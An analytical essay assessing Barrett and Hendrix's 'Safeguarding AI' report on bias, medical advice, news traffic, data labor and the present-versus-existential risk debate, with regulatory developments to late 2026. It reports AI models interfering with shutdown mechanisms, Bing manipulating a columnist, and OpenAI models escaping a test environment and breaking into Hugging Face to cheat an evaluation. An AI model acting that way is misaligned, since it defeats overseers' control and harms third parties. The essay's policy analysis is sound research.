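Barrett and Hendrix base their account of bias on a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major. Bender and colleagues argued that racist and misogynist views are more common in web text than in the population, and that a model trained on that text can amplify them. GPT-4's output was consistent with this. When a tester asked an early version for an antisemitic message that Twitter would not remove, it offered three suggestions. The released version was more restrained but still wrote a tweet expressing "dislike" of people who follow Judaism.

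"Safeguarding AI" also describes a hypothetical company that adapts a model for hiring by training it on the resumes of past successful applicants. If the company has favored white men, the model may disfavor everyone else. This prejudice comes from the company's own records, so it would remain even if the model's web data contained none. An endnote cites a 2018 Reuters story about a real case, in which Amazon scrapped a recruiting tool after finding that it marked down women's resumes.

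In a 2025 paper in PNAS Nexus, Jiafu An and colleagues had five general-purpose models, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 resumes with randomly assigned names that suggested an applicant's race and sex. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications and scored Black men lower. An and colleagues estimated that the gaps would change an applicant's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points.

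This is strong evidence, because the random assignment rules out real differences between the applicants as the cause. It supports Barrett and Hendrix on race but not on sex, where the bias ran the other way. Fine-tuning meant to remove prejudice against women may have overcorrected, though the experiment cannot show that. A gap of one to three points is small for one applicant but adds up if thousands of employers use the same few models.

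Barrett and Hendrix want companies to test for bias before release and to withhold any model whose harmful output they cannot reliably filter. Applied strictly, that standard would keep nearly every model off the market, including those that An and colleagues tested. It would be more practical to ask employers to measure the bias of a hiring tool and compare it with that of their human recruiters. Existing discrimination law gives employers some reason to do so. An executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to stop prioritizing cases based on unequal outcomes, which are the easiest kind to bring against an algorithm, but private plaintiffs can still sue.

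### Hallucination and medical advice

Two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientists, and withdrew it after three days because it invented papers and mathematical proofs. Barrett and Hendrix worry most about the effects of such a system sounding human. They cite ELIZA, a 1960s program that rephrased its users' statements as a therapist might and convinced some of them that it understood. Unlike a search engine, which presents several competing sources, a chatbot gives one fluent answer that a worried parent may see no reason to check.

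Barrett and Hendrix report that ChatGPT diagnosed 88 percent of 48 short medical cases correctly, against 96 percent for physicians and 54 percent for lay people. The percentages are right, but the model tested was the older GPT-3. Levine, Tuwani and colleagues (2023), in *The Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of the GPT-3 Artificial Intelligence Model*, used it because they could not test ChatGPT systematically, though they expected similar results from ChatGPT.

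A diagnosis counted as correct if it was among the top three guesses, and the lay people had searched the internet before answering. In emergencies, GPT-3 gave the right diagnosis 75 percent of the time and physicians 94 percent. On triage, which means judging how urgently a patient needs care, GPT-3 scored 71 percent, about the same as lay people and far below the physicians' 91 percent. Levine and colleagues also got GPT-3 to say that smoking during pregnancy is safe, which would have supported Barrett and Hendrix's argument better than the averages did.

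Newer models soon matched doctors on written cases. In *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4*, GPT-4 correctly diagnosed 44 of 45 cases and physicians 41, a difference that could be due to chance. Triage remained harder for the models, and the 2025 review *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* found average accuracy of 58 to 70 percent for language models and 47 to 62 percent for lay people.

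Patients may get poor advice from language models that score well on written cases. In a trial that Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford published in Nature Medicine in 2026, nearly 1,300 British adults had to work out what was wrong in a medical scenario and what to do about it. On their own, the models named a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time. People using the same models did so less than 35 percent of the time, no better than a control group that used whatever sources they liked. Users often left out important details, and the models mixed good suggestions with bad ones.

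The trial used models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. It still suggests that Barrett and Hendrix were right to focus on how people use chatbots, though they misidentified the problem. They feared that people would trust invented answers, but many people in the trial failed to get or recognize a correct answer that the model could have given.

Barrett and Hendrix suggested making chatbots sound less human. OpenAI did the opposite in 2024 with a voice mode that could laugh and change its tone. The report's broader remedy, consumer protection law, is now getting a serious test. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, following a suit by Florida in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions,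 gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. No court has decided these claims, but the suits show that state officials are willing to use consumer protection law as Barrett and Hendrix recommended.

### The news business

News sites depend on search engines to bring them the readers they need for advertising revenue. In 2023 Google and Microsoft began to put AI-written summaries above the usual search links. Barrett and Hendrix predicted that people who got their answer from a summary would stop clicking the links, but they had no traffic data because the features were so new.

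Recent data support the concern that AI summaries reduce traffic to other websites. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of Google searches that produced an AI summary and in 15 percent of those that did not. They clicked on a source cited in the summary only 1 percent of the time. Part of the gap may reflect the kind of question, since Google tends to show summaries for queries that have a short answer. But Google search traffic to news sites also fell by about a third in the year to November 2025, according to figures from the analytics firm Chartbeat that the Reuters Institute published in January 2026.

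None of Barrett and Hendrix's nine recommendations deals directly with this problem. The closest is that companies disclose whether they train on copyrighted material for which they should pay. Some companies have since signed licensing deals, such as OpenAI's with the Associated Press and News Corp, while The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft. But a fee for past articles does not replace lost readers, and small publishers have little power to demand one. Antitrust law looks more promising, because a publisher that wants to appear in Google's search results has had little choice about whether its work is used in the summaries. The European Commission opened an investigation into this in December 2025.

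Websites filled with AI-written articles are another source of competition. By May 2023, NewsGuard had found 125 sites that used AI to mass-produce articles, many of them to attract advertising. It counted 1,271 by May 2025 and more than 2,000 that October. NewsGuard was searching harder by then, but the growth is too large to come from better searching alone. The counts don't measure how many people read the sites.

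### The workers

"Safeguarding AI" does not list labor among its eight risks and covers it only in a box on data labelers and a few lines on newsrooms. The box cites a January 2023 Time magazine investigation, which found that Kenyan workers took home $1.32 to $2 an hour for labeling descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hate speech. OpenAI used their labels to train a filter for ChatGPT. The models became safer for users partly because these workers read the worst material, but none of the report's recommendations mentions their pay or health.

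More is now known about how such work affects people. In December 2024 a Kenyan court received medical reports on more than 140 former Facebook content moderators, all diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder. They had worked for Sama, which OpenAI also used as a contractor, and were suing Sama and Meta. They are therefore not a representative sample, and moderating social media differs from labeling text, but the material is similar and the number of cases is hard to dismiss.

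Data workers in the United States, like those in Kenya, can be poorly paid. A 2025 survey of 160 American data workers by the Communications Workers of America and the nonprofit TechEquity found a median wage of $15 an hour, and a quarter of them relied on public assistance. AI companies now also hire doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and grade difficult answers, often for far more. Companies rarely disclose what they pay. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* included an indicator for data workers' wages, and Wan and colleagues note that every company in the index's first edition was opaque about data labor.

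Barrett and Hendrix warned that automated articles would encourage newsroom layoffs, but their evidence was thin. Their endnote cites a 2017 story, from five years before ChatGPT, about software that filled in templates at The Washington Post. The Post cut about a third of its staff in February 2026, but automated writing was not the main reason. Its executive editor told employees that search traffic had fallen by nearly half in three years, which fits the warning about search summaries better than the one about automated articles.

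Barrett and Hendrix barely consider job losses elsewhere. They expect generative AI to make office workers and programmers more productive but do not ask whether employers will then need fewer of them. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found in 2025 payroll data that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed ones. Economists at Yale's Budget Lab studied the whole labor market that year and found no clear disruption. Both findings could be right if the effect began with young people in a few occupations. A report on immediate risks should have discussed possible job losses in more detail.

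## The argument for regulating immediate risks first

Barrett and Hendrix spread their main argument over several chapters. It comes down to four premises:

1. LLMs are not in themselves a threat to human existence.
2. They cause serious harm now, or soon will.
3. Talk of extinction distracts people from that harm.
4. Rules for today's systems are the best starting point for handling more dangerous ones later.

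Events since 2023 have supported the claim of serious harm fairly well for cyberattacks, sexual deepfakes and lost search traffic, but only weakly for elections. The claim that regulating present harms is a starting point for dealing with extinction risk matters most to the argument, because Barrett and Hendrix are also addressing people who fear extinction. Those people could agree that present harms are serious and still doubt that rules for them would help with a system nobody can control.

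### Could a language model become that dangerous?

Barrett and Hendrix's only argument for their first premise comes from Calvin Newport, the Georgetown computer scientist who wrote that a superintelligent system would not be an LLM. The premise was reasonable for GPT-4, which could not work for long without a person checking it.

LLM-based systems can do much more now. In October 2025 the best AI agent completed only 2.5 percent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index as well as a human professional. A year later Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that settled how fast computers can multiply large matrices, which mathematicians had worked on for decades, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI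 Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

Newport still thinks superintelligence is far off. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, from late 2025, he compared people who plan for it to bioethicists designing fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. He also wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce more than basic demonstrations, but that was soon out of date. By October 2026, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Still, about 88 percent of code changes needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. This gives Newport's view some support.

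In September 2026, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport repeated that making LLMs larger would not be nearly enough. But he now wants outside intervention in OpenAI and Anthropic, which he considers too reckless to reform themselves. He cited an incident from that summer in which OpenAI's models escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get data that would help them cheat on an evaluation. Newport expects more such "cyber mayhem" if the companies carry on as they are, but no catastrophe.

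People at the AI companies are more worried than he is. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to coordinate a slowdown, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly supported him, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026). Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, warned that AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026).

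Newport's prediction is a poor basis for policy, even though these warnings are not proof and executives may exaggerate what their products can do. Even if he is right that a pure language model will never become superintelligent, companies already turn language models into agents by giving them further training, software tools and internet access. Whether a dangerous successor to these agents would still count as an LLM is largely a matter of definition.

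Barrett and Hendrix were also less sure than their use of Newport suggests. They quote Sam Bowman, an NYU computer scientist then working at Anthropic, who wrote that developers of a larger model can expect valuable new abilities but can make few confident predictions about which ones, so they are "buying a mystery box." This unpredictability also counts against Newport's argument, since it makes dangerous abilities hard to rule out. Bowman and his colleagues had also found that RLHF could make models express a stronger desire to avoid shutdown. Barrett and Hendrix add that LLMs could not yet resist shutdown and may have picked up the idea from science fiction. In later tests, some models have interfered with shutdown mechanisms, sometimes after researchers told them not to.

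### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Barrett and Hendrix assert that "hyperbole distracts from the task at hand" but offer little evidence. Other critics made the case more fully in 2023. In March, an open letter calling for a pause in AI development cited the 2021 paper on bias by Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell. The four responded that "fearmongering and AI hype" in the letter overshadowed its better recommendations, such as watermarking, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor, according to DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*.

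Some critics also suspected that the industry talked about superhuman AI out of self-interest. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, said that industry figures who talk about this hypothetical technology "position accountability right out into the future," according to The Verge's *The Senate's hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*. In June, the editors of Nature told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday. They argued that the image of an all-powerful machine attracts investment to tech companies and weakens the case for regulating them.

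Part of this argument is a claim about public opinion, which Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant outside the control group saw five news headlines with short summaries about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

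The existential headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Worry about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment it rose by 0.18 points. In the second, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment, where every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

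This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget about bias or job losses. It provides little evidence about the effects of years of such coverage, or about how legislators and funders divide their time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanize chatbots, leaves the question about legislators and funders open for the same reason.

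It also looks doubtful that fear of extinction has distracted institutions from immediate harms, though the evidence is less direct. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) concludes that attention to immediate harms has not decreased, and in some cases has grown alongside talk of extinction. The federal privacy bill that Barrett and Hendrix wanted had already stalled in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Congress later passed its law against sexual deepfakes while the argument about extinction continued. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that by 2025 and 2026 the opportunities of AI, not its risks, were driving many political decisions. He has a stake in the subject, but his account fits the federal record better than the idea that fear of extinction displaced all other concerns.

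Experts do not divide neatly into two camps either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked the three risks that worried them most for the period up to 2030. No single risk was picked by more than 27 percent of them. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, followed by the concentration of power and then disinformation.

### Microsoft and testing in the wild

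Barrett and Hendrix argue that present and future dangers are linked by an "arms race" in which companies release products before they understand them. Their main example is Microsoft, which adopted ethical principles for AI in 2018 and opened an Office of Responsible AI in 2019. On February 2, 2023, its president, Brad Smith, promised to identify and reduce harms "ahead of time." Five days later the company unveiled its AI-powered Bing, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told journalists that "a race starts today."

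Bing insisted to some early users that the year was 2022. It claimed to have spied on Microsoft's developers through their webcams, which the company denied. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and he should leave his wife. Microsoft's Natasha Crampton told Barrett and Hendrix that Roose's experience was an extreme outlier that took very deliberate prompting, and that Microsoft acted within 24 hours to stop such behavior.

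In March Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team, which had helped product designers apply the company's principles. The team had about 30 members in 2020 and seven when it closed. In a recording obtained by the newsletter Platformer, a vice president told staff that there was "very, very high" pressure from the top to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. The recording is the best evidence in the chapter, because he was explaining the company's priorities to his own employees. But Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, and one company's conduct over two months can't show how the whole industry behaves.

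Some executives defended early release on principle. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, said that nobody can build the perfect product in a lab. Amodei said in February 2023 that a developer might have to release a model to a million people to discover some of its abilities, though he also worried about unknowingly building a model that was good at cyberattacks. Barrett and Hendrix say that early release uses the public as guinea pigs. They want companies to prove that a system is "safe and effective" for its intended use before release, as drug makers must.

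A drug trial tests one product against a particular disease, whereas people use a chatbot for thousands of purposes that its developer never planned, which makes the comparison with drugs less helpful. But companies can find out more in the lab than Amodei suggested in 2023. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 5, 2026), the two companies announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and are withholding the methods. Lab tests also need to be secure, because the Hugging Face break-in happened during the kind of in-house testing that Barrett and Hendrix recommend.

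In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, who helped collect signatures for the 2023 extinction statement, draw the same lesson from Bing's rushed release. They argue that present and future harms share root causes, including competitive pressure, weak accountability and developers' inability to reliably make systems behave as intended. If they are right, a rule that slows careless releases today would also slow the release of a catastrophic system.

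### The remedies meant to last

Barrett and Hendrix propose several measures that could plausibly serve both purposes. One is for companies to work on interpretability, the ability to explain why a model produces its output, before they build more powerful models. They write that designers should not release a risky system they cannot explain. Taken literally, this rule would have kept every large model off the market then and would still do so now. In 2025, Anthropic researchers published a method that traces some of the steps inside a model, but it gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

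They also want Congress to create a regulator for digital industries, either as a new agency or as a new branch of the FTC, with expert staff and authority over general-purpose AI. They compare it to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the stock market. Altman and Smith had both endorsed licenses for powerful models, and Smith said companies should notify the government when they start testing one. West told The Verge that licensing could become a "superficial checkbox exercise" that lets companies avoid real liability. Congress has not created such a regulator.

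The last measure is public computing power, so that academics and government scientists can test large models without depending on the companies. The National Science Foundation began a pilot program in January 2024, and technology companies donated some of the resources. The pilot is useful for research but falls far short of the "Manhattan Project" for trustworthy AI that the computer scientist Judea Pearl, quoted in the report, wants.

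States have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois' SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

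These laws use tools that Barrett and Hendrix would recognize, such as disclosure and outside scrutiny, but legislators wrote them mainly to address catastrophic risks. California's law, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Barrett and Hendrix expected rules for everyday harms to come first and prepare the way for rules on larger dangers, but lawmakers in these states acted on the larger dangers without waiting for comprehensive rules on everyday harms.

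### Models that companies never release

Most of Barrett and Hendrix's advice on testing applies at release, which leaves a gap if a company builds a dangerous model and uses it only internally. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

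A pre-release test would not stop a company from using such a model internally to write code or do research. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send summaries to the state, but it does not require them to get permission first. The regulator that Barrett and Hendrix proposed could have gone further if Congress had given it authority over training and testing, but they did not discuss internal use as a separate problem. The gap between public and private models was much less of a concern in 2023.

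### Barrett on Biden's order and OpenAI

Barrett applied the argument to President Biden's executive order on AI, issued four months after the report came out. He first credited Biden with "important initial steps" but said that companies must eventually bear the burden of proving their products safe, according to BigDATAwire's *Biden's Executive Order on AI and Data Privacy Gets Mostly Favorable Reactions* (2023). In a longer comment for Just Security, he objected that the order tried to address nearly every imaginable risk. He thought the administration should have put deepfakes, political misinformation and fraud ahead of speculative threats to humanity.

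Barrett also warned that a successor could reverse the order, and President Trump did so on his first day in office in January 2025. Barrett was right that only legislation would last. His complaint about priorities looks weaker now, because the order required developers to notify the government when they trained new large models and to report on their safety measures, as Just Security noted. Since the duty began with training, it could have covered a model that a company never released. The federal government has since moved away from such rules, and Trump told foreign leaders in November 2026 that "we oppose any form of robust regulation," according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026).

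In June 2024, nine current and former OpenAI employees accused the company of recklessness and secrecy. In the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Barrett took this as support for the report's warning about testing in the wild. The employees' complaint was broader than his, because they feared that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop its systems from becoming dangerous. In their open letter, they listed human extinction among the risks, alongside inequality and misinformation. Their complaint fits Brauner and Chan's argument about common causes better than an argument for dealing with present harms first.

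### The case for putting catastrophe first

The philosopher Huw Price offers a good reply to people who set existential risk aside. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a response to the Nature editorial, he argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower the probability at which people should take it seriously. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. Price suggests this rate as a crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that could kill everyone.

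Someone who is 95 percent sure that Newport is right still leaves a one in 20 chance that he is wrong. The chance of extinction is lower than that, since a superintelligent language model might turn out to be harmless, but it is still too high to ignore. Critics could object that Price's rule would let any sufficiently horrible fantasy block progress, but Price answers that experts give an AI disaster a probability that is far from tiny. In one survey of machine learning researchers that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median estimate for an outcome such as extinction was 5 percent. Such estimates are little more than informed guesses, but a regulator would have little better to use.

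Price's rule shows that governments should take the danger seriously, but not that they should deal with it before fraud or deepfakes. He wants them to address both. The better argument against Barrett and Hendrix's order is that there may be little time to prepare. Brauner and Chan noted in 2023 that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to surpass human cognitive abilities broadly within five to 20 years. They considered even 20 years a short time to build international institutions. Regulators can improve a fraud rule after criminals get around it, but they might not get another chance after losing control of a very capable system.

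In 2023, Barrett and Hendrix could fairly have answered that nobody knew how to write rules for machines that did not exist. That is harder to argue now that companies report models breaking out of their test environments. Barrett and Hendrix are still partly right that regulation should start with immediate risks, because regulators need the same skills and access to inspect a biased hiring tool as a dangerous model. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adds that the harms of existing systems could make other existential risks worse. For instance, a public that cannot agree on basic facts might respond badly to a pandemic. These are good reasons to start addressing present harms now, but they do not justify postponing work on the larger ones.

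### The argument in September 2026

The AI executives' call for a slowdown revived the debate about whether warnings of future risks distract from present harms. *Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026), published in Hendrix's outlet, Tech Policy Press, offered a new version of the case for focusing on present harms. It argues that companies present risk as a property of the model, which makes it a job for engineers and sidelines questions of rights and accountability. After the Hugging Face break-in, news reports described a "rogue" agent. An independent investigation had found that several human decisions about the test's design contributed to the incident, and an OpenAI team had noticed an agent from the experiment on the internet in May.

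This argument is stronger than the 2023 version, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments do not address it, because they measured how much people worry, not whom they hold responsible. But a company can be at fault for a badly designed test and also have a dangerous model. Holding the company liable would give it a reason to fix the test, but engineers would still have to work out how to contain the model.

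Other campaigners stopped choosing between the two concerns. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, said it did not trust AI executives but believed them about the danger. In *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), it called for rules that address the harm companies have already done and prevent future harm. On September 29, more than 60 civil society organizations and experts called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, meaning advanced models that could cause severe or widespread harm. Their statement, which appears in full in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), lists fraud, surveillance and lost entry-level jobs alongside the threat to human existence. The signatories want the moratorium to last until governments meet five conditions, including independent certification, legal liability for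 executives and a ban on capabilities that nobody can reliably control.

The moratorium would apply to development as well as sale, so unlike most of Barrett and Hendrix's proposals, it would cover models that companies do not release. It would also be much harder to agree on and enforce than anything they asked for, and Congress has not passed even their more modest proposals.
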